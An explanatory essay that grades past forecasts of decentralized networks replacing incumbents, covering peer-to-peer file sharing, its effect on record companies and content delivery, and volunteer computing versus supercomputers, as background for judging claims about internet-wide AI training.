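# Forecasts that decentralized networks would displace centralized incumbents: their track record, and what it implies for distributed AI training

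## What was predicted, and how can the predictions be scored?

In a decentralized network, the computers, disks, radios or internet connections belong to many independent owners instead of one company. Since about 2000, forecasters have predicted that such networks would replace record companies, supercomputers, cloud providers and telephone companies. Some now predict the same for the companies that build AI.

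In the October 2002 issue of *Wired*, MIT Media Lab co-founder Nicholas Negroponte described cheap Wi-Fi radios that would pass messages from neighbour to neighbour, "leaping from lily to lily like frogs", with less and less need for a telephone company's network. In July 2026, Jake Brukhman, who runs the investment firm CoinFund, made a similar case about AI in Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*. He argued that models trained on thousands of separately owned machines were catching up with those trained in corporate data centres: "The question is no longer whether the gap will close, but when."

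The two forecasts were made nearly twenty-four years apart. Both predict that equipment owned by many people will take over the work of a large company's installation. The first met doubts at once. Techdirt's *Negroponte Focusing On WiFi* (2002), written by a fan of Wi-Fi, suggested that Negroponte tended to expect things to catch on faster and more easily than they do, and that companies such as AT&T and Nokia would resist.

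### Who owns the hardware

Many decentralized networks have a central component. Napster, a music-sharing service, kept its index of songs on its own server, while the songs were stored on users' computers. In 2000 the internet writer Clay Shirky proposed a test for such cases in *What Is P2P ... And What Isn't* ("P2P" is short for peer-to-peer): "Who owns the hardware that the service runs on?" Napster's users owned most of the machines that ran it, whereas Yahoo owned most of its own.

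By that test, Napster was a decentralized network, and so is a science project whose university server sends calculations to volunteers' home computers. A company's own linked data centres are not, however far apart they are. The incumbent is the established, centrally run organisation or industry that a forecaster expects will be replaced.

### The idle-resource argument

Shirky also gave an early version of the argument behind most of the later forecasts. He assumed that there were 100 million personal computers on the internet, each with a 100 MHz chip and a 100 MB drive, which was a cautious guess even then. Together they would have ten billion megahertz of processing power and ten thousand terabytes of storage, much of it unused. The general argument is that people own a vast amount of equipment that they have already paid for and that sits idle much of the time, and that the total exceeds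 what any single organisation owns. A network that gathers even a small part of it should therefore outdo the incumbent.

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler, in *Sharing Nicely* (2004), explained where the idle capacity comes from. Some goods are "lumpy", meaning they are sold only in whole units, so someone who buys a computer gets a whole machine's worth of calculation whether or not they have a use for it. Some are also "mid-grained", meaning ordinary people can afford them but one owner doesn't use their full capacity. Goods with both properties leave idle capacity throughout a society. Benkler's examples were personal computers and cars with empty seats, and the theory also covered Wi-Fi radios and music sharing. Whether a good is mid-grained depends on wealth as well as engineering. Benkler classed a car or a PC as mid-grained in the United States and large-grained in Bangladesh, and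 a steam engine as large-grained anywhere.

Later writers repeated the argument with updated quantities. According to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), the public had 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as universities and research laboratories. *Pando* (2018), a paper on software for pooling personal devices, likewise claims that individuals together own more computing power "than any organization ever did". *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world's stock of AI chips is equivalent to about 15.7 million Nvidia H100s. The largest single data centres hold about 300,000 H100 equivalents, less than 2% of the total.

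So the premises are mostly sound. The weak step is inferring what people contribute from what they own, and David Anderson's *BOINC* (2019) gives the figures to measure the difference. Anderson led the development of BOINC, the software that most volunteer-computing projects run on. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18.

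Anderson started from 2 billion consumer computers at about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, a theoretical total of 6,000 exaFLOP/s. Studies suggested that 5% to 10% of people who hear about volunteer computing take part, and that their desktop machines are available about 60% of the time. Applying both rates gives 180 to 360 exaFLOP/s. The projects were actually getting 93 petaFLOP/s, or 0.093 exaFLOP/s, about one two-thousandth of the lower estimate. Part of the shortfall is probably because most computer owners never hear about volunteer computing.

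"Already paid for" is also only partly true. Anderson put the cost of running a typical large project, which supplied roughly one petaFLOP/s, at about $100,000 a year, and the cost of renting the same capacity from Amazon at $42 million. For the scientist, the saving is enormous, but volunteers still paid for electricity, internet access and the upkeep of their machines, so some of the saving came from shifting costs to them.

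Advocates disagree about how to get more owners to contribute. Benkler expected sharing without payment to work better than a market when contributions are small and numerous, because pricing each one is costly and payment can reduce people's wish to help. Gensyn, a company working on decentralized AI training, took the opposite view, arguing in *GPT@home* that volunteer projects stay small beside commercial ones because volunteers bear all the costs. Brukhman also proposes paying contributors, using cryptocurrency. Several networks already pay people who supply resources in units of cryptocurrency called reward tokens, so their records are a partial test of whether payment lets decentralized projects grow as large as commercial ones.

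### Why training an AI model is a harder case

The AI model behind a chatbot is a long list of numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. Computers process enormous quantities of text, measure how far off the model's predictions are, adjust every parameter slightly, and repeat. Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet up to the end of 2025 had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable models of their day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

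The volunteers' computers that searched radio signals for extraterrestrial life in the SETI@home project never had to exchange data with one another, but machines that train one model together must keep combining their adjustments to it. Their training speed therefore depends on the connection's bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency, the delay before the data arrives. Latency slows training most when a model is too big for one machine, because the machines holding its pieces must wait for one another many times within a single step.

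In Gensyn's example, a model with one billion parameters, at two bytes each, produces 2 gigabytes of adjustments per training step. Sending these over a connection of one gigabit per second takes at least 16 seconds, and in the simplest arrangement the processors sit idle meanwhile. At 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI gives as a typical home upload speed, sending them would take almost four and a half minutes. Epoch AI calculated that a model of 671 billion parameters would take about 5,000 years to train at that speed without any reduction in traffic. Researchers have since found ways to cut the traffic several hundredfold.

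Distributed training is the umbrella term for training one model on computers in more than one place. Two very different activities go by that name:

- *Internet-wide training* uses the machines of many independent owners over ordinary internet connections. Brukhman's forecast is about this.
- *Multi-site training* is one company's use of several of its own data centres, joined by dedicated fibre. No incumbent is at risk from it, because incumbents are the ones doing it.

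### The scoring scheme

Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from old forecasts of ten years or more and found most of them very hard to grade. For example, a 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" cannot be checked because it came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 was specific enough to check. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and few had much reason to be accurate because nobody planned to check their forecasts.

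The entry for each forecast starts with who made it, when, and what they expected, followed by whether it included a target date and a measure, and what the forecaster stood to gain.

Brukhman's forecast gives no date, and the article does not define the gap in terms that a reader could check. Brukhman also has a financial stake in the forecast. Its evidence includes a June 2026 training run by the company Pluralis, and *Our Investment in Pluralis*, by Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma, announced that CoinFund had invested in that company. The Fair Observer article discloses that CoinFund holds investments in the field but does not name Pluralis. An investor can still be right, but the forecast carries less weight as evidence than it would from someone with no stake in the outcome.

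A forecast from 2006 looks easier to score because it has a measure. In *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, Anderson and Fedak counted roughly 1 million participating machines among 1 billion PCs, or 0.1%, and wrote that the share "could increase by one or two orders of magnitude", to between 1% and 10%. Anderson's 2019 paper gives 700,000 active devices and more than 2 billion computers, a share below 0.04%. The later count may leave out projects that the earlier one included, but the share would have to be almost thirty times higher to reach 1%. Even so, Anderson and Fedak might fairly call the forecast pending, since they wrote "could" and set no deadline.

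Generous grading can rescue almost any forecaster. The essay *futurist predictions* tells of a list of 147 predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, for which an admirer had announced 86% accuracy. A stricter reading of the same list produced 7%. For that reason the grades used here describe what happened to the network, not whether the forecaster's wording can be made to fit. There are four:

- *Displacement*: the network takes over most of the use or revenue that the incumbent had.
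- *Absorption*: incumbents take up the network or its technique as part of their own service.
- *Niche*: the network lasts and is useful, but holds a small share of the activity.
- *Closure*: the network shuts down or falls out of use.

A case can earn two grades, for instance when a network survives in a niche while the incumbent adopts its methods. Absorption is the grade that advocates most often count as a win. Brukhman cites Google DeepMind's work on decentralization technology as a sign that the objections are falling. If DeepMind ends up using such methods to join its own data centres, the technique will have succeeded, but the forecast that independent owners would outdo the frontier labs will not have come true. The grades test only the prediction of replacement, so a network that survives in a niche has not failed in every sense. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, writing in October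 2026 for the Decentralization Research Center, found that frontier-scale training remains concentrated, but also that alternatives to concentrated AI do not depend on matching the frontier.

The grade rests on three measures: the network's absolute size, its share of the activity, and what became of the incumbent. Forecasters like to quote the first, which can mislead badly on its own. Take an invented network that stores files on its members' spare disks, in competition with a group of storage companies:

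| Files stored (invented units) | Year 1 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 10 | 100 |
| Storage companies | 90 | 4,900 |
| Network's share | 10% | 2% |

The network's promoters can truthfully announce that it grew tenfold in five years. Over the same period, its share fell from 10% to 2%, and the companies it was meant to replace grew more than fiftyfold. In a declining industry, by contrast, a network may gain share while it shrinks. The third measure guards against being misled by such gains, and against crediting a network with an incumbent's decline when something else caused it.

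### Limits of the sample

Forecasts based on past cases use a reference class, the set of cases with which a new one is compared, and a base rate, the share of those cases that had a given outcome. The choice of reference class can determine the forecast. To judge how far internet-wide training might grow, for example, Epoch AI compared it with Folding@home, the largest volunteer-computing project, and Bitcoin's network of specialised machines. Together, the two comparisons suggested that it could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold.

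The sample is small and includes only cases with enough data to score, so it is not random. Suppose there were six cases and none ended in displacement. If the true rate of displacement were 39%, six misses would still occur about one time in twenty, so six misses alone could not rule out fairly good odds of displacement. The cases are also not independent, since much the same argument inspired most of them.

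Memorable failures are probably over-represented, because a network that was supposed to destroy an industry and then collapsed makes a good story, while one that became part of daily life is no longer thought of as a decentralized network. Selection also works in the other direction. Muehlhauser noticed that people list the forecasts that support their view of long-range forecasting, with believers citing successes and doubters citing failures. Brukhman's precedents are all successes: the personal computer over IBM's mainframe, the internet, and open-source software. The first falls outside the definition used here, because buyers of personal computers did not pool them to provide a service. Readers who find that definition too strict and count the personal computer will get a higher base rate.

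Scoring only the forecasts with a date and a number would leave out most of them, including Brukhman's, and would mainly test the most careful forecasters. Grading what happened to the network avoids this problem, but deciding what counts as "most of the use" or "a small share" requires judgment in borderline cases, and defenders of an undated forecast can always say it will still come true.

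## Did peer-to-peer file sharing displace record companies and central servers?

Napster opened in 1999, and by the autumn of 2000 about 20 million people were using it to copy songs from one another's computers. Its success led people to forecast that free copying would put the record companies out of business, and that peer-to-peer delivery, in which users' computers send data directly to each other, would replace companies' central servers. People often conflated the two forecasts, but either could have come true without the other. Pirate websites on ordinary servers might have ruined the record companies, or the record companies might have prospered by selling music over a peer-to-peer network.

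### The forecasts and their critics

*The Heavenly Jukebox* (Mann, 2000), an article in The Atlantic, described "technophiles" who believed the major labels would "rapidly cease to exist" because the internet made copying so easy that nobody could charge for music. The law professor Eben Moglen argued this most fully in *Liberation Musicology*, published in The Nation in early 2001 after an appeals court had ruled against Napster. He called the ruling "the beginning of the industry's end". He argued that Napster's users could switch with one click to OpenNap, free software that let anyone run a replacement for Napster's song index, and that the labels would then have nobody to sue but their own customers. Moglen thought no business could survive that. The companies might live on as hired promoters and packagers, but they would be "anything but owners of the music they market to the world".

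Others made shorter versions of the forecast in 2002. A former head of the London-Sire label told the Chicago Tribune that the big record companies were "fast becoming relics" (Kot, 2002). The columnist Michael Wolff expected music to shrink to the size of book publishing, in a piece reposted by the magazine Arthur as *The music industry is becoming the book business (minus the literacy)* (2002). David Bowie predicted an "absolute transformation" of music within ten years, with labels and distributors no longer working in the same way (Fortune, 2016). He expected music to become like running water or electricity, and musicians to have to live by touring.

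Mann doubted that the labels would collapse, partly because publishers had beaten pirates before. Around 1900, unlicensed sheet music filled the streets of London. The publishers persuaded Parliament to pass a stricter copyright law, hired more than a thousand men to destroy pirated copies, and took the leading pirate to court, after which the trade soon collapsed. Prospect's *Why Napster matters* (2000) gave a different reason for doubt. Users liked Napster partly for its convenience, and in one survey 60% of college users said they would happily pay $15 a month for it. The article advised the labels to open "a universal jukebox with an all-you-can-eat monthly subscription".

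The best-known forecast about servers came from Intel. On 24 August 2000 it announced a working group on peer-to-peer standards with 18 other members, including IBM and Hewlett-Packard. In the press release, *Intel Forms Peer-to-Peer Working Group* (2000), the Intel executive Pat Gelsinger predicted that peer-to-peer might do as much for the internet as browsers had. He argued that companies already owned plenty of processing power and storage in their desktop machines, which could take over jobs such as file serving. Four days later, in Salon's *Why Intel's into P2P* (2000), Damien Cave called this a disguised sales pitch, because people would need PCs with faster chips, which Intel sold, if desktops did the work of servers.

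Intel's chairman, Andy Grove, was more careful at a conference that October. According to Intel's *Keynote Transcript* (2000), he noted that Napster had gained users at nearly ten times the pace of earlier web services, and he counted 76 peer-to-peer startups. But he expected peer-to-peer networks to "augment" the internet, not replace it. Two other panellists questioned whether Napster's growth had much to do with its design. Ray Ozzie, whose own startup was building peer-to-peer software, thought people simply wanted music. Yahoo's co-founder Jerry Yang joked that a pile of free Intel chips on a street corner would also attract an exponentially growing crowd.

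Andy Oram, an editor at the technical publisher O'Reilly, went further than Grove. He wrote in September 2000 that "There are no more clients and servers", in an article excerpted in Webster (2000), *Peer-to-Peer Makes the Internet Interesting Again*, but immediately added that the servers might just be hidden. In *A Network of Peers*, the opening chapter of O'Reilly's 2001 collection *Peer-to-Peer*, two founders of a peer-to-peer startup described the existing network model as "turned on its head". In the book's afterword, Oram (2001) admitted that Napster depended heavily on a central server.

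Gene Kan, a programmer and the public face of the file-sharing network Gnutella, made the forecast that is easiest to check. In a July 2002 column, he suggested that peer-to-peer delivery might do to Akamai "what interstate trucking did to railroads". Akamai runs a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers placed close to users so that web pages and videos load quickly. In a draft quoted in Intel's *Remembering Gene Kan*, Kan wrote that peer-to-peer had proved cheap and able to grow, but that nobody had found a clear way to make money from it.

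### How the systems found and moved files

A file-sharing system has to find someone who has the file and then copy it. Napster handled the first step centrally. Each user's program sent Napster's server a list of the songs on that user's computer. When someone searched for a song, the server replied with the names of connected users who had it, and the searcher's computer copied the song directly from one of theirs. Because every search depended on Napster's server, a court order against one company was enough to end the service, which shut down in July 2001.

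Gnutella had no central index. Each computer knew a few others and sent them its search, which they passed to their own neighbours, and so on. Every message carried a counter that each machine reduced by one, and machines dropped any message that arrived with its counter at zero. Replies travelled back along the same path, and the searcher then connected directly to a machine that had the file. No company operated the network, so there was no operator to sue and no central server to shut down.

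Searching Gnutella generated a lot of traffic. Suppose every computer has four neighbours and the counter allows five steps. A search can then reach at most 4 + 12 + 36 + 108 + 324 = 484 computers, all of which must handle the message, and it can't find a song stored on any other computer. Allowing a sixth step reaches up to 972 more computers but roughly triples the traffic for every search. As Gnutella grew, each user could therefore search a smaller share of it. The cryptographer Hal Finney, discussing its problems in *Re: Free riding on Gnutella white paper* (2000), concluded that a usable peer-to-peer system that could grow was harder to build than it looked.

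BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, handled only the copying of files, and users searched for them on ordinary websites. A publisher splits a file into small pieces and posts a "torrent", a short description that contains a digital fingerprint of each piece and the address of a tracker, a server that lists who is currently downloading the file. A newcomer's program gets that list, connects to several users on it and requests different pieces from each, usually the rarest first, so that no piece disappears. It checks each piece against its fingerprint. Meanwhile it uploads the pieces it already has, mostly to the users who are sending it the most.

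This last rule gives people a reason to contribute. Cohen had worked on Mojo Nation, a system whose users earned credits by supplying files and spent them on downloads. BitTorrent replaced the credits with direct barter.

BitTorrent's capacity grows with demand because every downloader is also an uploader. Let *F* be the size of the file, *S* the server's upload speed, *u* the upload speed of each user and *N* the number of users. A server working alone must send *N* copies, which takes *NF/S*. If everyone uploads, the total upload speed is *S + Nu*, so the best possible time is *NF/(S + Nu)*. As *N* grows, that time levels off at *F/u* instead of rising without limit. Here are the best-case times for an invented example, with a 1-gigabyte file, a server that uploads 100 megabits per second and users who upload 1 megabit per second each:

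| People downloading | Server alone | Everyone uploads | 70% upload nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 10,000 | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 100,000 | 93 days | 2.2 hours | 7.4 hours |

The last column matters because many users upload nothing. They make everyone's download about three times slower in the larger cases, but the download time still levels off. A bigger problem is that capacity falls when demand does. Once demand fades, an old or obscure file may have nobody left to upload it, whereas a company's server still holds a copy.

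### Free riding on Gnutella

The 70% figure comes from *Free riding on Gnutella* (2000), by Eytan Adar and Bernardo Huberman of Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory. Over one weekend in August 2000, they used a modified Gnutella program to record the messages that passed through it for 24 hours, moving it around the network to see more users. After excluding about 2,000 users whose shared internet addresses made them hard to count, they were left with 33,335 computers offering about 3.1 million files.

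Of these computers, 22,084, or 66%, shared no files. Allowing for users whose connections could block uploads raised the share to almost 70%. The top 1% of computers, 333 machines, offered 37% of all the files, and the top 20% offered 98%. Of the 11,585 computers that offered files, 63% never answered a search, while the top 1% gave nearly half of all the answers. The number of files a user shared was almost unrelated to how often that user could answer, and the most useful computer offered only 695 files.

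In *Free riding on Gnutella*, which covered 2000, Adar and Huberman concluded that the network might collapse as users kept taking without giving. They also concluded that it was easier to attack than its users believed, since the record industry could sue the few hundred people who supplied most of the music. A critic in Telepolis' *Sharing and hoarding* called the data important but the conclusions questionable. The critic had a point about collapse, because copying a song doesn't use it up. Free riders burden such a network only when they take up scarce upload capacity or clog the searches. Still, *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) reported that the network's performance had deteriorated further by 2005.

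The labels sued individuals. In *Driven to Download*, a public radio report from about 2004, Karr reported nearly 7,000 lawsuits. He also cited an estimate by the research firm BigChampagne that nearly 20 million Americans were using file-sharing networks, more than ever before. So neither free riding nor the early lawsuits ended file sharing. Free riding mainly made these networks less decentralized than they looked, because a small minority of users did most of the work that a company's servers would otherwise do.

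### Peer-to-peer's share of internet traffic

For several years, file sharing filled a large part of the internet. How large depends on where and how people measured it:

| Who measured, and when | What they measured | Peer-to-peer share |
|---|---|---|
| CacheLogic, 2004 | Contents of traffic inside internet providers' networks | about 60% |
| ipoque, 2007 | Contents of traffic at providers and universities in several regions | 49% (Middle East) to 83% (Eastern Europe) |
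| Labovitz's team, July 2007 | Contents of traffic at five consumer providers | 40% |
| Labovitz's team, July 2009 | The same five providers | 18% |
| Labovitz's team, July 2007 | Port numbers of traffic between networks, 110 providers | 3.0% |
| Labovitz's team, July 2009 | The same kind of traffic, by port number | 0.9% |
| Sandvine, 2018 | Traffic of internet providers worldwide | 3% of downloads, 22% of uploads |

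Craig Labovitz's team measured peer-to-peer's share of internet traffic in two ways. For the same month, counting port numbers gave 3% and inspecting the traffic's contents gave 40%. A port number is a label that normally shows what kind of program sent the traffic, but file-sharing programs often chose random ports to avoid detection, so counting by port missed most of them. The five providers where the team inspected contents probably had more file sharing than average, since many providers bought the inspection equipment partly to control it. CacheLogic and ipoque sold equipment for managing peer-to-peer traffic, so they had an interest in showing that there was a lot of it. Peer-to-peer probably made up roughly half of the traffic on home connections in the mid-2000s, and less of the traffic that passed between large networks.

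The decline is clearer than the peak. By either of Labovitz's methods, peer-to-peer's share of traffic fell by more than half in two years. Total traffic between networks was growing by about 45% a year, so it roughly doubled over the same period. If the five providers' traffic grew at that rate, the volume of peer-to-peer traffic on their networks hardly changed, and its share fell because other traffic grew.

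Most of the growth was in web traffic, and much of it was video. Network operators told Labovitz's team that many file sharers had moved to streaming sites such as YouTube and to download sites such as MegaUpload, which stored files on their own servers. Users of these sites avoided slow torrents with few uploaders, throttling by internet providers and the risk of a lawsuit. According to MENOG's slides *Trends in Internet Traffic Patterns*, peer-to-peer was one of the largest threats facing carriers in 2006 and the fastest-declining type of traffic in 2010.

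Delivery meanwhile became more concentrated. In July 2007, 150 of the internet's roughly 30,000 networks sent 30% of the traffic between networks. Two years later, 150 networks sent more than half. *Internet Traffic 2009-2019* (Labovitz, 2019) reported preliminary results showing that traffic had almost entirely moved to content delivery networks and that the number of significant sources was shrinking fast. BitTorrent still made up more than a fifth of uploads in Sandvine's 2018 figures, but largely because home users upload little else. By Sandvine's 2024 report, it had lost first place in uploads too.

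### Spotify, Skype and the iPlayer return to servers

Three well-known services started with peer-to-peer delivery and later dropped it. All three were legal, unlike Napster, so they are a better test of the technology itself.

The BBC launched its iPlayer in 2007 as a program for downloading television shows, with viewers' computers passing the files to one another. At the end of 2008 the BBC replaced this with ordinary downloads from servers. Anthony Rose, who ran the service, explained that some viewers disliked having their upload capacity used, and some of them had monthly data limits. The wholesale price of bandwidth was also falling, so the BBC saved less by using viewers' connections. Most viewers preferred to stream shows immediately.

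Spotify launched in 2008 with a design that used both its own servers and listeners' computers to deliver music. The program fetched the first seconds of a song from a Spotify server so that playback could start at once, then looked for the rest on other listeners' computers. In 2010 the Spotify engineers Gunnar Kreitz and Fredrik Niemelä reported that only 8.8% of the music data played came from Spotify's servers, while 35.8% came from other users and 55.4% was already stored on the listener's own computer. Saving so much bandwidth helped the young company, but its phone app never took part in the sharing, and listeners were moving to phones. In 2014 Spotify said it was phasing out the peer-to-peer system because it now had enough servers to deliver the music itself.

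Skype, an internet calling service that opened in 2003, relied most heavily on its users' computers. It turned those with good connections into "supernodes", which tracked who was online and helped connect calls. In December 2010 a fault in one version of Skype for Windows crashed the program on about 40% of the connected computers, including more than a quarter of the supernodes. This overloaded the remaining supernodes, and Skype was down for about a day, until its engineers set up thousands of temporary supernodes of their own.

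Microsoft bought Skype in 2011, and by 2012 it had replaced the supernodes running on users' computers with roughly 10,000 servers in its data centres. Matthew Kaufman, a Microsoft engineer, later cited phones and tablets as a reason for the change. They run on batteries and spend much of their time asleep, so they can't relay other people's calls or reliably receive messages. Microsoft closed Skype in 2025.

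In each case the users' equipment helped while the service was small or bandwidth was expensive. The savings later shrank, but the complaints and failures continued. Akamai, which Kan had expected to become the railroad, increased its revenue from $145 million in 2002 to about $4 billion in 2024, although by then only about a third came from content delivery.

Akamai also adopted peer-to-peer delivery. In 2007 it bought Red Swoosh, a company that specialized in it, and later offered its customers a system in which more than 25 million users' computers helped deliver large files under Akamai's control. Techdirt's *Intel Napsterizes Internal Network* (2001) reported that Intel had already set up its own Napster-like system for sharing multimedia files among employees, to reduce the load on its servers and network. By Shirky's test, Intel's system was not decentralized, because one company owned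 all the machines.

The forecast that peer-to-peer delivery would replace central servers therefore gets two grades, niche and absorption. Millions of people still use BitTorrent, but servers deliver almost everything else. Gelsinger's comparison with the web browser is too vague to score. Grove's forecast was the most accurate, since he expected peer-to-peer only to "augment" the internet.

### What happened to the record companies

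Global music sales had started to slip before Napster could have had much effect, from $41.5 billion in 1995 to $38.5 billion in 1999 at shop prices (Fox, 2002). In the United States, CD sales reached a record in the first half of 2000, just as Napster was taking off, and the long decline came afterwards.

Record companies' revenue fell about 40%, from $22 billion to $24 billion in 1999 to a low of $13 billion to $14 billion in 2014, according to the IFPI, the industry's trade body. The IFPI now counts what record companies receive, which is less than what customers pay in shops, and it recalculates past years as exchange rates change, so its editions differ somewhat. Streaming subscriptions then reversed the decline. After ten years of growth, revenue reached $29.6 billion in 2024, with 69% coming from streaming. That was a record in nominal terms, but still about a third below 1999 after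 adjusting for US inflation.

Economists disagree about how much of the fall in sales file sharing caused. Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf compared song downloads with weekly album sales in late 2002 and could not distinguish the effect from zero, while Stan Liebowitz attributed the whole decline to file sharing. Part of the disagreement is about other changes at the time. From 2003, for example, Apple's iTunes store sold single songs for 99 cents, so customers no longer had to buy a $15 album to get one hit. Sales fell soonest where broadband and file sharing spread first, so file sharing probably did substantial damage, but we cannot say that it caused the full 40%.

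Some of the gains went outside the record business. In Prospect's *Off the record*, from about 2007, the analyst Keith Jopling said that record sales were in long-term decline while live music, merchandise and online music were in "rude health". Bowie had been right about touring. Apple took a cut of every download. Spotify became the largest subscription service, with revenue of about €15.7 billion in 2024, most of which it pays to the owners of the music.

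These owners are mostly the companies whose end Moglen had predicted. The five major labels of 2001 merged into three, Universal, Sony and Warner. They sued more than 30,000 individual file sharers in the United States before stopping in 2008. When Spotify needed licences to open, the labels could ask for shares in the company as well as royalties. Owning the recordings let the labels collect from the streaming services, although Moglen had expected that ownership to become worthless once anyone could copy them.

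The IFPI's estimate that 95% of all music downloads in 2008 were unauthorised supports the forecasters. The estimate covers pirate websites as well as peer-to-peer networks, and the IFPI was lobbying for stricter laws, but even a much lower figure would mean that most downloads were unauthorised. This would count as displacement if downloading had been the whole music business, but people also got music from CDs and radio, and the labels' revenue, though much reduced, was still many times what the file-sharing companies earned. Napster and its best-known successors closed. The forecast that file sharing would end the record companies is graded "closure" for those file-sharing companies and "niche" for file sharing as a whole.

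How wrong the forecasters look depends on the year in which they are judged. In 2014, twelve years after Wolff's column, the prediction of a much smaller industry looked right, and Bowie's ten-year deadline had passed with sales still falling. By 2024, revenue had more than doubled. The October 2000 article in Prospect holds up best. The monthly subscription to a universal jukebox that it described is roughly what Spotify sells, although Spotify opened eight years after the article and the industry's revenue took another six years to begin recovering.

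## Did volunteer computing overtake supercomputers?

Intel's peer-to-peer working group hoped in 2000 to use the processors of idle office PCs as well as their disks. By then more than a million people were letting scientists use their home computers. SETI@home, which a team at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in May 1999, searched recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico for signals from other civilisations. Folding@home, which Vijay Pande's laboratory at Stanford launched in October 2000, simulated how proteins fold.

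Researchers call this volunteer computing, and it meets Shirky's test for a decentralized network. The incumbents are supercomputer centres, where governments and universities run machines with thousands of processors joined by very fast links.

### How a project divides and checks the work

SETI@home's server cut the telescope's recordings into slices, each covering a short stretch of time and a narrow band of frequencies. A volunteer's computer downloaded a slice of about 350 kilobytes, analysed it for several hours in the background, and sent back about one kilobyte of results. The volunteers' computers did not need data from one another. At first, volunteers had to install a new version of the program whenever the analysis changed, according to *SETI@home* (2025), the team's own account. In 2005 the project moved to Anderson's BOINC software, which updates itself and lets volunteers divide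 a computer's time among several projects.

Anyone can join, so a project cannot trust the results it receives. Some machines make errors, and some volunteers cheat to climb the public rankings. In the basic method, Anderson explains, the server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the answer if they agree, or sends the job to a third if they don't. Running every job twice halves the project's capacity, so BOINC can instead count how many correct results in a row each machine has returned and check the reliable machines only occasionally. In simulations of moving molecules, tiny rounding differences between processors can grow until two machines working correctly return different results, so BOINC can send both copies to computers of the same type.

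Folding@Home simulated proteins by running many short simulations from different starting shapes and combining them statistically. A single long simulation is hard to divide among volunteers' computers because each moment depends on the one before. According to *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009), one processor could simulate about one nanosecond of a protein's motion per day, so ten microseconds would take 27 years. To combine the short simulations, researchers group similar shapes into "states", count how often the simulations pass from each state to each other state, and calculate the protein's long-run behaviour from those counts.

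Suppose a protein has two states, closed and open, and short simulations show that it opens with probability 0.01 per time step when closed and closes with probability 0.09 when open. In the long run, it is open 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 10% of the time. No single simulation has to run long enough to show this. A real model has thousands of states but uses the same kind of arithmetic.

Even so, one stage of the method suits volunteers less well, because researchers choose the best starting shapes in rounds, each based on the results of the last. In *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) ran these rounds for the coronavirus's spike protein on Microsoft's cloud, with 22 simulations in each. They then sent a varied set of the resulting shapes to Folding@home's volunteers for the long computation.

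### How little data the machines exchanged

According to *Phase Transitions in Disordered Systems* (2010), volunteer computing cannot split up a problem whose parts must communicate, and its inputs and outputs must be small enough to send over the internet.

Anderson and Fedak quantified the second limit. A computer that performs one billion operations per second can download 450 megabytes in an hour over a one-megabit-per-second connection. If a job needs less data than that per hour of calculation, the processor stays busy. SETI@home needed about 25 kilobytes per hour of calculation, which would take a fifth of a second to download. Some astrophysics programs needed 660 megabytes, so the processor would have sat idle for part of every hour.

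Training one AI model on many volunteers' machines runs into both limits. Volunteers have nevertheless helped build strong game-playing programs. Gensyn, which cites volunteer computing as a precedent for its own plans, mentions Leela Zero, a Go program that played more than ten million games against itself on volunteers' machines from 2017 to 2021. The games could be played independently of one another, but the project's organiser trained the neural network on them centrally.

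### The forecast that the gap would grow

In 2004, *HEP@Home*, a paper on using BOINC for particle physics, repeated the claim, then common among supporters of public computing, that it could provide more power than any supercomputer and that "the disparity will grow over time". As evidence, the paper compared SETI@home, which ran at 60 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s), with "one large conventional supercomputer" at about 12. This overstated the volunteers' lead, since Japan's Earth Simulator, then the fastest machine in the world, had reached almost 36.

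SETI@home soon lost its lead over supercomputers. IBM's BlueGene/L had reached 281 teraFLOP/s by November 2005, and three months later Anderson and Fedak measured SETI@home at a sustained 95.5 teraFLOP/s.

The same two authors expected "many projects with hundreds of thousands of hosts" (participating computers). About 30 projects shared the 700,000 devices that Anderson counted at the end of 2018, an average of 23,000 each. BOINC's original design was meant to produce a growing population of projects and volunteers, but Anderson, who had spent years building it, wrote that "This has not happened".

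### The companies that sold idle time

Around 2000, several start-ups tried to turn volunteer computing into a business. They planned to offer people money, prizes or the chance to support a good cause in exchange for their PCs' idle hours, and to sell the computing power to drug companies, banks and engineers for less than the cost of a supercomputer.

Popular Power planned to pay its users but closed in March 2001 after failing to raise more money. Entropia hosted a volunteer search for AIDS drugs, then turned to selling software that let a company pool its own desktop PCs. It had closed by the mid-2000s. United Devices, where Anderson was for a time chief technology officer, ran a cancer-research project with Intel and Oxford University that attracted more than a million computers. Like Entropia, it earned its money from corporate software. It shut its public network in April 2007 and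 merged with Univa, another software company, later that year.

In early 2001 Juno, a free internet provider, changed its terms of service so that it could require subscribers to leave their computers on and run calculations for its clients. The plan came to little, and Juno merged with a rival the same year.

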